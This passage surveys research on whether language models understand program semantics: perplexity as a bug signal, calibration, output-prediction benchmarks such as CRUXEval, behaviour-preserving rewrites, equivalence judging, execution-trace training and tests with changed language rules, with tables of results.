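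Fixing a copying mistake had the opposite effect, raising the line's cross-entropy by 5.75 bits per token. A programmer had copied a line containing `maxChunkSize` from elsewhere and forgotten to change the name to `maxHeaderSize`. The wrong line was predictable because it matched existing code. In another case, the model flagged a correct line only because it introduced a logger that was new to the project.

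Because of examples like these, the raw probabilities are of limited use for finding bugs. Inspecting the 5% of lines with the lowest probability worked only 17% better than inspecting lines chosen at random. It worked more than twice as well as random only after the researchers compared each line with others of the same grammatical type and gave more weight to types with many past bugs.

Much larger models have not fully solved this. In *Revisiting Unnaturalness for Automated Program Repair*, Yang, Kolak and colleagues (2024) used three neural models to look for the faulty line in 395 documented Java bugs. A standard method, which ranks lines by how often failing and passing tests run them, put the faulty line first for 24 bugs. Ranking lines by improbability alone did so for 38 bugs with InCoder, a model built to fill gaps in code, but for only 9 with StarCoder and 5 with Code Llama.

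Using InCoder to reorder the six lines that the standard method ranked most suspicious worked better, putting the faulty line first for 55 bugs. But the same reordering reduced the number of bugs for which two stronger bug-finding tools put the faulty line first, from 69 to 57 for one and from 87 to 81 for the other.

Probabilities were more useful for choosing between possible fixes. Yang and colleagues took 1,290 fixes for 197 bugs, all of which passed the available tests although only one per bug was correct. They scored each fix by how much it lowered the average loss relative to the code it replaced. The correct fix ranked first for 127 bugs, compared with 85 for the best earlier ranking tool. The probabilities therefore carried information about correctness that the tests had missed. Running programs to build contrast pairs has the same limitation, since it reveals only the differences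 in behavior that the tests expose.

The signal was unreliable, however. In a larger collection of 2,147 fixes, 76% of the correct ones made the code more probable, but so did about 38% of the wrong ones. Yang and colleagues argue that even an ideal language model would not solve this problem, because predictability is not the same as correctness. A model may give a higher probability per token to a subtly wrong solution in several readable lines than to a correct but dense one-liner.

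### Wrong code that looks likely

Zhang and colleagues deliberately built errors that a model rates as plausible. They worked with diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens in any order instead of writing from left to right. In each program they hid one token and used a small model, Open-dCoder, to get the five most probable candidates for it. They excluded the original token and inserted the most probable remaining candidate of the same kind.

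Of the 3,200 programs this produced, 2,761 (86.3%) failed their tests. In one, `distance < threshold` became `distance >= threshold`. In another, a running balance started at 1 instead of 0. For operators, the inserted token was on average about 975 times as probable as a random operator. But the original token usually ranked first, so in a direct comparison the model would usually have given the correct program a higher probability. The experiment shows that a model's next most probable token is often syntactically normal but breaks the program.

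The researchers also measured how easily a model's probabilities reveal where an error is. They changed one random token in each program and checked whether the model gave it one of the lowest probabilities. The wrong token had the lowest probability in only 9% to 18% of the programs, depending on the model. It was among the lowest five in 51% to 77%, and a typical function body had just under 60 tokens. With the plausible errors, the share of programs in which Open-dCoder gave the wrong token the lowest probability fell from 15% to 9%.

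Part of this weakness comes from the standard training of diffusion models, which teaches them to predict hidden tokens but not to give visible wrong tokens a low probability. Zhang and colleagues trained LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, to do both. The share of HumanEval programs in which the wrong token had the lowest probability rose from 17% to 61%. These figures may not apply to left-to-right models, which learn to predict every token they read.

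A single wrong token also poorly represents the errors that small models make on their own. Zhang and colleagues collected 940 failing programs written by Open-dCoder and counted the token edits between each one and the reference solution. The median was 59, and only four programs were within four edits. These counts overstate the distance to a working program when another correct solution is closer than the reference, but they suggest that contrast pairs with one changed token test something narrower than the ability to write working code.

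*The Counterfeit Conundrum* (Gu, Li et al., 2024) studies complete but incorrect programs that models wrote themselves. The researchers sampled solutions to programming problems and kept the incorrect ones that passed weak checks, such as at least 10% of the tests, calling them "counterfeits". Because the models generated these programs, each was probable enough to appear in ordinary use, so counterfeits are cases where likely code is wrong.

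Gu and colleagues then asked models to judge equal numbers of correct programs and counterfeits in words, which is a different ability from assigning probabilities. Code Llama 34B, DeepSeek-Coder 33B and GPT-3.5 were right about 60% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and their errors were mostly counterfeits they accepted as correct. GPT-4 was right about 80% of the time. Models judged their own counterfeits no worse than those of other models, so the difficulty seems to come from the programs themselves rather than from a bias towards their own work. These models date from 2023 and early 2024, and GPT-4's higher score shows how quickly such results can change.

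### Does a high probability mean that a program works?

The comparisons so far are about which of two programs is more probable. Someone who uses a model's suggestions would rather know how likely a single program is to work, and the probability of its text doesn't show that. A function with 200 tokens and a perplexity of 2 has a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰, or about 6 in 10⁶¹, but it may still be almost certain to work. Its probability is tiny because the model divides probability among a vast number of other texts, many of which do the same thing with different names and layout.

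Researchers therefore use other numbers, such as the average probability per token, as measures of confidence and test whether they are calibrated. A calibrated model is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) describes the two usual measures of calibration. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

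Suppose a model writes ten programs with a confidence of 0.9 each, and six of them pass their tests. The calibration error is 0.3, and the Brier score is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33. If the model's confidence had been 0.6 for every program, its calibration error would be 0 and its Brier score 0.24. But a constant 0.6 doesn't help identify the four programs that fail. A contrast pair tests only whether a model can tell correct programs from incorrect ones, which is separate from whether it is well calibrated.

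A model's calibration can also depend on what counts as correct. *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (Spiess, Gros and colleagues, 2024) compared models' confidence with exact matches to known code and with test results. Exact matching checks whether the model reproduced what a programmer wrote, while tests check whether the code behaves correctly, so a confidence score could be well calibrated for one and misleading for the other.

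*When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) compared five confidence measures with test results for three small code models. The average entropy of a model's predictions over a program's tokens correlated only weakly with correctness. The share of several sampled solutions that passed the tests had the strongest correlation, as expected, since this measure already includes test results. One method in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) seeks more specific information by asking the model to state the probability that each line is correct and will need no edit.

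The weak correlation fits the earlier result for Codex-S, where choosing the program with the highest average log-probability solved only slightly more problems than a single attempt. Average log-probability is weak evidence of whether a program works, and running the program gives much stronger evidence.

### Same behaviour, different probability

A model often gives different probabilities to programs that do the same thing (see the first section). A difference in probability between two programs is therefore evidence about whether the model understands what they do only when they differ in little besides behaviour.

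Some of the remaining difference may reflect how easy the code is for people to read. In *Does Surprisal Predict Code Comprehension Difficulty?*, Casalnuovo, Devanbu and Morgan (2020) gave people code snippets with the same meaning but different probabilities under a language model. People took longer to correctly answer questions about the less probable versions. If programmers avoid forms that are hard to follow, a model can predict code better by giving equivalent programs different probabilities.

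The effect has proved hard to find in whole methods from real projects. For the 50 Java methods mentioned earlier, Rong and colleagues found a correlation of 0.18 between perplexity and how badly people did on questions about the code. For 20 short functions whose output people had to work out, the correlation was 0.26. Neither differs reliably from zero in samples this small. They also compared 171 pairs of Java code from before and after an edit that a reviewer had requested to make the code easier to understand. The earlier version had the higher perplexity in 81 pairs, slightly less than half.

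One reason may be that people disagree about which code is hard. For 25 of the 50 methods, between 40% and 60% of the answers were correct, so the answers didn't clearly show whether those methods were easy or hard. When only the methods with a clear result were included, the correlation for one summary of perplexity still varied by model, from 0.15 to 0.38 across nine models.

Rong and colleagues contrast this with an experiment by Abdelsalam and colleagues (2025), who recorded brain activity and eye movements while 24 people read short snippets, some of which contained a construct known to confuse programmers. Higher perplexity at the confusing spot was associated with stronger signs of confusion. The experimenters had chosen the spot in advance and measured perplexity only there.

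## Asking a model to predict what a program outputs

Output prediction gives the model a program and an input and asks for the result. The test scores only that answer, checking it against an interpreter's output, so predicting names or layout well does not raise the score. This avoids a problem with contrast pairs, which compare the probabilities of two texts and so give results that still depend partly on how common each text is.

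This function does the same as one from the standard early test, with different names and one line fewer:

```
def trim(text):
    shorter = text.rstrip("a")
    return shorter.rstrip("e")

assert trim("xxxxaaee") == ??
```

The method `rstrip("a")` removes every `a` from the end of a string. The input ends in `e`, so the first `rstrip` removes nothing, and the second removes the two `e`s and leaves `"xxxxaa"`. Given the original version, GPT-4 answered `"xxxx"`, which would be right if the two calls were reversed. A model could arrive at that answer from a loose association, since the code strips `a` and `e` and the input ends in both.

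### CRUXEval

Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024) introduced this test in *CRUXEval*. Each time, they gave Code Llama 34B the name of one of 69 standard Python methods for strings, lists and dictionaries, and asked for a short function that used it, with five inputs. This produced 102,000 functions and about 489,000 inputs, and they ran the functions to get the outputs. They then discarded functions with imports, randomness, decimal numbers or more than trivial arithmetic, and drew 800 at random from the rest, each 3 to 13 lines long. They wanted problems that a good programmer could solve in about a minute without taking notes.

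GPT-4 predicted 63% of the outputs correctly when it answered directly and 81.9% when it first wrote out its reasoning. The best open models got 44% when answering directly. Some of GPT-4's errors seem to come from losing track of the program state. In one function, a loop appends to a list while reading items by their position from the end. GPT-4 gave the answer that would be right if the list had not grown. Other errors look like effects of names. One function calls `str.removeprefix(prefix, s)`, which removes `s` from the start of `prefix`. The names suggest the reverse, and GPT-4 followed them even after reasoning.

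Output prediction also distinguished models that scored similarly on coding tests. WizardCoder 34B, which is Code Llama 34B trained further on material from GPT models, scored 73.2% on HumanEval compared with Code Llama's 53.7%, but did no better on CRUXEval. A model can therefore get better at writing solutions to standard problems without getting better at following code. Among base models, the two scores tended to rise together, much as coding scores rise when bits per character fall.

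### Scores in 2026, and the effect of written reasoning

Harder tests have replaced CRUXEval, on which a 32-billion-parameter model that Meta released in September 2025 scored 94.3% when it wrote out its reasoning. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) describes one built from 371 Python and C++ programs, mostly solutions to programming contest problems. In each of 400 cases, the model predicts a program's final output for two inputs, one that leads to a short run and one that leads to a longer run. Two more questions ask for the values of several variables in the longer run, at a fixed point inside a loop and just after the loop ends.

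The table gives the percentage of right answers, with missing answers counted as wrong. All models worked without tools.

| Model and reasoning setting | Output, short run | Output, long run | State inside loop | State after loop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal | 46.2 | 32.5 | 7.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
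| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, high | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, off | 12.2 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Whether a model reasons before answering affects its score more than which model is used. Scores for immediate answers are closer to what perplexity measures, because a model reading an ordinary file has to assign a probability to the value after `==` without first working it out. Scores after reasoning reflect what the model can do when it can write down intermediate states and read them back.

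The longer runs were harder for every model that reasoned. Across 2,397 Python comparisons, switching to the longer run turned 528 right answers into wrong ones and 147 wrong answers into right ones. Length may not be the only cause, because a new input also changes the numbers and the path through the code. The state questions also require the model to get several values right in a fixed format, so they differ in more than difficulty.

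A right answer on a long run does not prove that the model followed each step. One program in the test has a loop that reads a string of 0s and 1s and updates two counters. When the input is `01` repeated k times, the program always prints k(k + 1). With 501 repetitions, the loop runs 1,002 times and the program prints 501 × 502 = 251,502. A model that works through a few repetitions and notices the pattern can skip the rest. That is arguably a better way to understand the program than simulating it, but it is a different ability from tracking state.

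All these scores come from public programs. The inputs are new, so a model cannot have memorised the exact answers, but it may know the algorithms well. A routine from NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks, was far harder than the contest programs. GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning got 6 of 120 questions about it right, and no other setting got any right. One routine is too little to represent library code in general, but the result suggests that success on contest programs may not carry over to it.

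Anyone who reads a published score also needs to know whether the model could run code, because a model that can run Python will score near 100% on any short program, whether or not it could have predicted the output. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that an interpreter makes output prediction unnecessary in practice, but reply that a good code model should still be able to follow simple code, as a strong programmer can. The practical objection matters little when the test is meant to measure semantic knowledge.

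### Does a right answer survive a rewrite?

If a model works out what a program does, a behaviour-preserving rewrite should not change its answer. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, tested this with five kinds of rewrite:

- replacing a name with a random string such as `eAJMfVcq`;
- mirroring a comparison, so that `n % 2 == 0` becomes `0 == n % 2`;
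- swapping the branches of an `if` statement and negating its condition;
- turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop;
- unrolling a loop, which means running it once or twice fewer and writing out the missing repetitions after it.

They applied the rewrites to CRUXEval and to 479 contest programs from LiveCodeBench, and checked that each rewritten program still passed its assertions. Each program had up to two variants per kind of rewrite. The models explained their answers, and most got up to five attempts, with a message to try again after each wrong answer.

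The nine models ranged from Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, both from late 2025. This table gives the percentage of programs that each of four models solved. The last column is the share of programs that a model failed in the original form but solved in at least one rewritten form.

| Benchmark and model | Original | Renamed | Mirrored | Branches swapped | `while` loop | Unrolled | Only after a rewrite |
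| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **LiveCodeBench** | | | | | | | |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1 | 98.5 | 81.0 | 78.3 | 72.4 | 29.0 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3 | 100.0 | 68.1 | 76.0 | 71.4 | 55.3 | 29.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 62.6 | 76.6 | 58.5 | 50.7 | 49.1 | 18.4 | 29.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 38.6 | 46.8 | 34.2 | 30.1 | 34.4 | 9.4 | 26.9 |
| **CRUXEval** | | | | | | | |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.0 | 87.0 | 47.9 | 52.9 | 42.2 | 23.0 | 4.6 |
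| Gemini 3 | 76.8 | 66.2 | 50.9 | 41.2 | 29.1 | 24.4 | 15.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 59.6 | 64.9 | 36.1 | 33.5 | 29.0 | 16.1 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26.5 | 37.5 | 17.4 | 19.2 | 15.0 | 6.6 | 21.4 |

Taken at face value, the drops are large. Unrolling a loop lowers GPT-5.2's score on LiveCodeBench by 68 points and Gemini 3's by about 70. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska conclude that the models lack a true understanding of semantics and that more training on code will not fix this.

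There is reason to doubt much of that, because the percentages are shares of the programs in each benchmark, and a program without a loop cannot be unrolled. If such programs stay in the total, they count as failures for every model. The figures fit this explanation. On LiveCodeBench, all nine models kept between 24% and 33% of their original score after unrolling, although the original scores ranged from 33% to 100%. If unrolling confused the models, the strong ones should have lost proportionally less than the weak ones. It seems more likely that only about a third of the programs contained a loop that the researchers could unroll.

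Renaming avoids this problem because nearly every program has a name to change. GPT-5.2 solved 98.5% of the renamed LiveCodeBench programs, so renaming must have been possible for at least that many. Gemini 3 solved every original but only 68.1% of the renamed versions, and at least 30 points of that loss must come from programs that the researchers did rename. GPT-5.2 solved 72.4% of the `while`-loop programs, so by the same reasoning at least 17 points of Gemini 3's drop from 100% to 55.3% come from programs that the researchers did rewrite.

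Net scores also hide gains and losses that partly cancel out. Renaming lowered Gemini 3's score on CRUXEval by only about 11 points, from 76.8% to 66.2%. But the model solved 14.4% of the programs only after renaming, so it must have failed about 25% that it had solved before. Its result changed on roughly 40% of the programs, compared with about 6% for GPT-5.2.

All versions of a program give the same output, so if a model solves only one of them, its answers depend on something besides what the program does. That could be the wording of the code or chance. Each rewrite gives the model another attempt, and a model that is right half the time will often get at least one of several versions right. The extra attempts probably also explain why renaming raised Qwen2.5-Coder's score by 14 points, since random names are hardly easier to follow. A fairer test would ask about the unchanged program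 the same number of times and compare the success rates. Without that comparison, the last column shows that the models were unreliable on these programs, but not that the rewriting caused it.

The near-perfect LiveCodeBench scores may also reflect memorization. The collection dates from 2024, before the release of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, so both models may have trained on it, as Orvalho and Kwiatkowska note. Recalling answers to familiar programs would be consistent with Gemini 3's lower scores after renaming, but GPT-5.2 may have seen the same programs and its scores did not drop.

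Experts also read every explanation that led to a right answer on LiveCodeBench. They found flawed reasoning behind 55% of the right answers from Llama 3.2, 50% from Mistral 7B, and 0.2% from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. The experts may have been lenient. In one published example labelled sound, Llama 3.2 lists six points (1, 2, 5, 6, 7 and 8) and then correctly answers that there are seven. In another, GraniteCode answers `True`, learns that this is wrong, and switches to `False`, with an explanation that gives the initials of "an" and "apple" as "an". Because the function can return only two values, learning that `True` was wrong gave away the right answer.

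### Changing control flow and data flow in unfinished code

*Do Large Code Models Understand Programming Concepts?* (Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2024) describes an older experiment that applied rewrites to code completion instead of output prediction. The researchers rewrote reference solutions from three sets of programming problems and cut each original and its rewritten version at the same place. A model then completed both versions, and the researchers ran the results against unit tests.

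Each rewrite targeted one concept. Rewrites for control flow, the order in which statements run, either negated the condition of an `if` statement and swapped its branches or exchanged two statements that do not affect each other. Rewrites for data flow, the way values pass from one statement to another, gave a variable a new name from the point where the program reused it for a new purpose. This leaves the behaviour the same but makes the old name misleading to use after that point. Other rewrites renamed variables throughout, either with random strings or by shuffling the existing names.

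The measure was the share of problems that the model passed with one version and failed with the other. It counts changes in both directions, unlike a net score. The share was above 20% for some of the ten models on some rewrites. In one example, StarCoder completed a function correctly after an `if` condition but wrongly when the condition was negated, which meant the code to write next belonged to the other branch.

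These models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the rates are out of date. The design is still useful for showing whether a model's understanding carries over into the code it writes. Like the output tests, it has the weakness that a model that samples its completions at random may pass once and fail once on the same prompt.

### Judging whether two programs do the same thing

To judge whether two programs are equivalent, a model has to compare the programs themselves, because equivalence covers every valid input and output prediction covers only one at a time. *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (Sun, Uchôa and colleagues, 2026) built a test from solutions submitted to programming contests in C++, Java and Python. Two solutions counted as equivalent if both passed all the contest's tests, and as different if only one did.

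Some models gave almost the same answer to everything. Mistral 7B called essentially every cross-language pair equivalent, so it was right on 100% of the equivalent pairs and 1 or 2% of the non-equivalent ones. On a benchmark with equal numbers of both, this gives a score of about 50%, which looks the same as random guessing. Reporting accuracy separately for each kind of pair shows the difference.

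OpenAI's o4-mini was the best of the nine models that took the full test. For pairs in different languages, it recognised 81 to 85% of the equivalent pairs and 87 to 93% of the non-equivalent ones. Its accuracy depended heavily on how the pairs were produced. It judged 97% of pairs correctly in a benchmark of small, automatically edited programs, 91% where the edits only renamed variables, and 82% where two people had written the programs independently.

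o4-mini was much worse at telling equivalent programs from different ones when the problems were difficult. On the easiest problems, it called 83% of the equivalent pairs and 5.5% of the different pairs equivalent. On the hardest, the figures were 54% and 33%. Among the different pairs, it was also more likely to answer "equivalent" when the programs had a similar structure, while similar wording alone had no clear effect. The effect of structure remained after the researchers allowed for difficulty, length and language, but it was small compared with the effect of the true answer. So o4-mini mostly responded to real differences in behaviour but was sometimes misled by similar structure.

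A typical mistake involved two programs that collect the prime factors of a number. One divides the number by each factor it finds and the other does not, so later steps of their loops work with different values. The model identified the shared method but missed this difference. The researchers classified 55 genuine errors by hand. In 21 of them, as in this example, the model described the general approach correctly but missed a detail of the execution. Another 11 came from mistakes about a language feature or a built-in function.

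The researchers found these errors by asking o4-mini about each of 900 pairs three times with identical prompts. Its answers were inconsistent on 18% of the pairs. That rate is a useful baseline for the rewriting experiments, where some of the changed answers must also be random variation.

o4-mini was consistently wrong, or wrong at least twice, on 81 pairs. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash both got 19 of them right, and all three models failed on 24. These pairs cannot be used to rank the models, because the researchers picked them for being hard for o4-mini. In 17 cases the model was right and the label was wrong. Most of these came from problems that accept several valid outputs, where two correct solutions may print different things. Any benchmark that infers equivalence from tests will contain some false labels.

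### Training on execution traces

Ordinary code rarely includes the information needed for these tests. Developers can add it to the training data by running programs and recording what happens. Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team did this for Code World Model, the 32-billion-parameter model mentioned above. According to *CWM* (2025), the team collected Python functions, generated inputs for them, and recorded the local variables after each line. It traced more than 120 million functions this way, and also traced contest solutions and the tests in real software projects. The team then used another model to rewrite 75 million traces in plain English.

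This is a simplified trace of the function `f` from the section on next-token prediction, run on the input 2. Two dots mean that a value has not changed.

```
f(2)            {x: 2}
y = x + 3       {x: .., y: 5}
x = y + 1       {x: 6, y: ..}
return x + y    returns 11
```

In the unit test `assert f(2) == 11`, the program's behaviour determines only the value 11. In the trace, the program and its input determine everything: which line runs next, which variables change, and their new values. Some tokens are easy because the model can copy the text of a line from the function, but it must first predict which line runs next, and it cannot copy a value that appears for the first time. Training on traces therefore removes the dilution that makes perplexity on ordinary code a poor guide to whether a model can predict execution. Traces also break a calculation into small steps, so no single prediction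 needs much computation.

To measure the effect, the team trained several 8-billion-parameter models that differed only in the last seventh of their training data. The table shows their results before any training as assistants. The loss is on the real bug fixes in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of problems from open-source software.

| Data in the last stage of training | CRUXEval outputs correct (%) | Loss on real bug fixes |
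| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 45.4 | 0.64 |
| Baseline and GitHub code changes | 44.6 | 0.55 |
| Baseline, GitHub code changes and execution traces | 73.9 | 0.54 |

This is direct evidence that the loss on ordinary code and the ability to predict outputs can change independently. Adding GitHub changes reduced the loss by 0.09 but did not improve output prediction, while adding traces improved output prediction by 29 points and hardly changed the loss. Someone comparing only the losses of the last two models would have judged them equally good.

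The gain also did not extend to SWE-bench, where, after further training, the model with traces fixed 18.4% of the problems and the model without them fixed 18.6%. Predicting the output of a short function is close to what the model learns from traces, while repairing a large project requires many other skills. The experiment does not establish that the model with traces would handle unusual programs better, such as code run under changed language rules.

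Even after trace training, the full-size model did much better when it could work through a problem before answering. *CWM* reports that it got 66.6% of CRUXEval's outputs right when answering immediately, 87.7% when writing out the full trace, and 94.3% when reasoning in ordinary language. When asked whether programs would eventually stop, it was right on 94% of them with reasoning but only 37% without, worse than the 50% it would have got by always answering yes.

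Writing out a trace also makes errors easier to locate. *Debugging code world models* (Rahmani, 2026) tested the same model on CRUXEval and found that 73% of its wrong predictions involved strings, although strings made up only 46% of the outputs. The paper also tested the model on programs built by nesting simple functions. With non-string data such as numbers and lists, the model got all 70 programs of five nested functions right. With string functions that it got right 95% of the time individually, its accuracy fell to 75% for two nested functions and 25% for five. If the errors were independent, accuracy for five would be about 77%.

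Rahmani traces the problem to the tokeniser. The characters `-.` form a single token on their own, but in the string `a-.-.b` the tokeniser groups them differently, so that token never appears. A model asked to split the string at `-.` then has trouble finding the separator. The error seems to come from how the characters are tokenised, not from misunderstanding what splitting means. A model's output, right or wrong, may therefore not reflect whether it understands the program's semantics.

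Behaviour-preserving rewrites raised the score on CRUXEval here from 85.0% to 90.4%. Rahmani split nested expressions into separate steps, or replaced string methods with loops over single characters. He rewrote only the programs that the model had failed, so part of the gain may again come from a fresh attempt. But the rewrites were meant to make intermediate values visible in the trace, and they show that a program's form affects how easily the model can execute it.

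Longer programs caused a different kind of error. Rahmani had the model follow up to 128 lines that each shuffled the values of a few variables, and its accuracy fell sharply beyond 64 lines. In its trace, the model usually updated the variables correctly but wrote down the wrong next line of the program, which made every later state wrong. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at each step and the model filled in only the new state, it was still 90% accurate after 128 steps.

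## Testing whether a model follows changed language rules

In the output prediction tests, every program ran under the ordinary rules of its language, so a model could find the right answer either by applying those rules step by step or by having learned from a great deal of code which results usually go with which programs. These two methods give different answers when the rules change. If a prompt states that `+` now means subtraction, a model that relies on learned associations will answer 5 for `2 + 3`, and a model that follows the stated rule will answer −1.

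This test keeps familiar symbols but changes what they mean, the reverse of a behaviour-preserving rewrite. The prompt describes an invented language, and the model has to state what a program in that language does. This goes further than swapping `len` and `print`, which Python itself allows and which the researchers scored by probability.

### One program under two sets of rules

Take this short program in a C-like language:

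```
a = 7;
b = a + 2;
if (b > a) { c = b - a; } else { c = a * 2; }
```

Suppose the new rules exchange `+` with `-`, `*` with `/`, and `>` with `<`.

| Step | Usual rules | Exchanged rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `a = 7` | `a` is 7 | `a` is 7 |
| `b = a + 2` | `b` is 9 | `b` is 5 |
| `b > a` | true, since 9 is greater than 7 | true, since 5 is less than 7 |
| `c = b - a` | `c` is 2 | `c` is 12 |

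A model that uses the usual meanings will answer 2, and one that follows the new rules will answer 12. A model that exchanges the arithmetic but reads `>` in the usual way will decide that 5 is not greater than 7, take the other branch and divide 7 by 2, which is 3 in whole-number arithmetic. A wrong answer can show which rule the model missed.

The two columns describe different calculations, and one could be harder than the other. Researchers can avoid this problem by exchanging the symbols in the program as well:

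```
a = 7;
b = a - 2;
if (b < a) { c = b + a; } else { c = a / 2; }
```

Under the exchanged rules, this version goes through the same states as the original does under the usual rules, and ends with `c` equal to 2. Only the link between symbols and operations differs, so a drop in score must come from that change.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, made the general argument for tests of this kind. They treat a task as a function that depends on background conditions as well as on its input. If a model has learned a general procedure, it should do equally well when the conditions change, provided the new version is no harder. One of their 11 tasks used ThonPy, a fictional version of Python that counts positions in lists and strings from 1 instead of 0. In Python, `"code"[1]` is `"o"`, but in ThonPy it is `"c"`.

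Wu and colleagues also asked simple control questions, such as the result of one list lookup, to check that a model had understood the new condition at all. Across the 11 tasks, GPT-4 and three other models of the time usually did better than chance under the changed conditions, but consistently worse than under the normal ones. The researchers concluded that the models had some general skill but also relied on narrower procedures specific to the usual conditions.

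### A small language with its rules in the prompt

Thimmaiah and colleagues built a benchmark around this idea, PLSemanticsBench, and presented it at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. Its language, C*, has integer variables, assignments, `if` and `while` statements, and commands for leaving a loop or stopping the program. They chose a C-like language because braces mark where each block begins and ends, whereas in Python a model would have to work this out from indentation.

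The prompt contains the grammar of C*, its complete semantics as formal rules, a worked example and a program. The model has to give the final value of every variable, and an answer counts only if all of them are right. The researchers wrote the semantics in two notations. One is the small-step semantics from the first section, with 78 rules. In it, the usual rule for adding two numbers looks like this, leaving out the bookkeeping for loops:

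$$\frac{v_3 = v_1 + v_2}{\langle v_1 \;\texttt{+}\; v_2,\ \sigma\rangle \to v_3}$$

In the lower line, a number replaces the expression and the program state σ stays the same. The upper line gives the condition for this step. The lower `+` is a symbol in the program and the upper + is ordinary addition, so the researchers can make `+` mean subtraction just by changing the upper + to a minus sign. Two more rules evaluate the left and right operands first. The other notation, the K framework, handles operand evaluation automatically and needs just one rule for addition and 36 rules in all.

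Thimmaiah and colleagues changed the semantics in two ways. The first swaps the meanings of paired operators: `+` and `-`, `*` and `/`, `<` and `>`, `<=` and `>=`, `==` and `!=`, and "and" and "or". The second replaces operators and keywords with letters from Caucasian Albanian, a rare historical script, so that a model can learn what they mean only from the rules. The worked example in the prompt has the same answer in every variant, so the symbols in the programs seem to change along with the rules, as in the second version of the example above.

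They tested 11 models on three sets of programs:

- 162 programs that the researchers adapted from solutions to coding problems, with a median of 19 lines and random strings in place of meaningful variable names;
- 165 programs that a language model translated from C++ contest solutions, with a median of 106 lines;
- 165 programs that a fuzzer, a tool that produces random valid programs, generated with deeply nested loops and conditions, with a median of 794 lines.

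### Results on the short programs

This table gives the percentage of the human-written programs for which a model got every final value right. The first column of scores is from prompts without formal rules, and the others are from prompts with the K rules.

| Model | No rules | Usual rules | Exchanged meanings | New symbols |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini, answering directly | 31 | 26 | 6 | 8 |
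| GPT-4o-mini, writing out its reasoning | 68 | 78 | 2 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 32B | 84 | 93 | 21 | 72 |
| QwQ 32B | 93 | 98 | 71 | 82 |
| o3-mini | 94 | 100 | 41 | 84 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 99 | 79 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93 | 100 | 97 | 94 |

The last five are reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. They did almost perfectly under the usual rules, but exchanging the meanings lowered their scores by 3 to 72 points. Chance variation does not explain gaps this large, because the standard deviation of their scores over three runs was at most about 5 points.

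Because the scoring is all-or-nothing, rare lapses can lower a score a lot. Suppose a model applies each exchanged operator correctly 99% of the time and a run contains 20 such operations. If the lapses are independent, the model will get the whole program right only about 82% of the time (0.99^20 ≈ 0.82). GPT-5-mini's 79% could therefore come from rare slips back to the usual meaning, while the distilled Qwen model's 21% implies far more frequent ones.

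Most models did much better with the new symbols than with the exchanged meanings. Thimmaiah and colleagues attribute this to associations learned in training. A letter from an unfamiliar script has no usual meaning in code, so no learned meaning conflicts with the stated rule, but `+` means addition in nearly all the code a model was trained on. The GPT-4o-mini results fit this explanation, because more careful execution does not help a model that follows the wrong rules. Written reasoning tripled the model's score under the usual rules and raised it from 8% to 38% with new symbols, but did not help with exchanged meanings.

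### Could the models read the rules?

A model might fail the main tests because it cannot read formal notation, so the researchers first gave each model two kinds of multiple-choice question with five options. One asked for the formal rule that matched an English description, and the other asked for the description that matched a rule. Where they could, they took the wrong options from closely related rules, such as other rules for the same operator. Most models got nearly everything right, including with the exchanged meanings and new symbols. The exceptions were GPT-4o-mini and the smallest Qwen model, which scored only about 80 to 90% when choosing small-step rules.

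This check rules out the simplest explanation, but recognising one rule is much easier than applying dozens in sequence. The notation also had a large effect in the main test. QwQ solved 71% of the programs with exchanged meanings when the prompt used K rules and only 7% when it used small-step rules, although both describe the same language. o3-mini did better with small-step rules, solving 63% compared with 41% for K rules. A low score in one notation therefore does not show that a model cannot follow the exchanged rules.

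Another possible confound is that tokenisers split the Caucasian Albanian letters into several tokens, which nearly doubled the length of a typical program. The researchers repeated the test with symbols that take only one token each. Under the small-step rules, GPT-4o-mini scored slightly lower with these symbols, falling from 8.4% to 7.0% when it answered directly and from 21.8% to 19.3% when it wrote out its reasoning. The extra tokens therefore did not cause its low scores. The researchers did not run this control on the other models.

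### Longer programs and complete traces

The generated programs were much harder, even under the usual rules. With K rules, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 100% on the human-written programs but 69% on these. Exchanging the meanings lowered its score from 69% to 26%, while using new symbols lowered it to 49%. GPT-5-mini fell from 51% to 14% with exchanged meanings, and QwQ fell from 16% to zero. On the translated programs, which were intermediate in difficulty, Gemini fell only from 94% to 85%.

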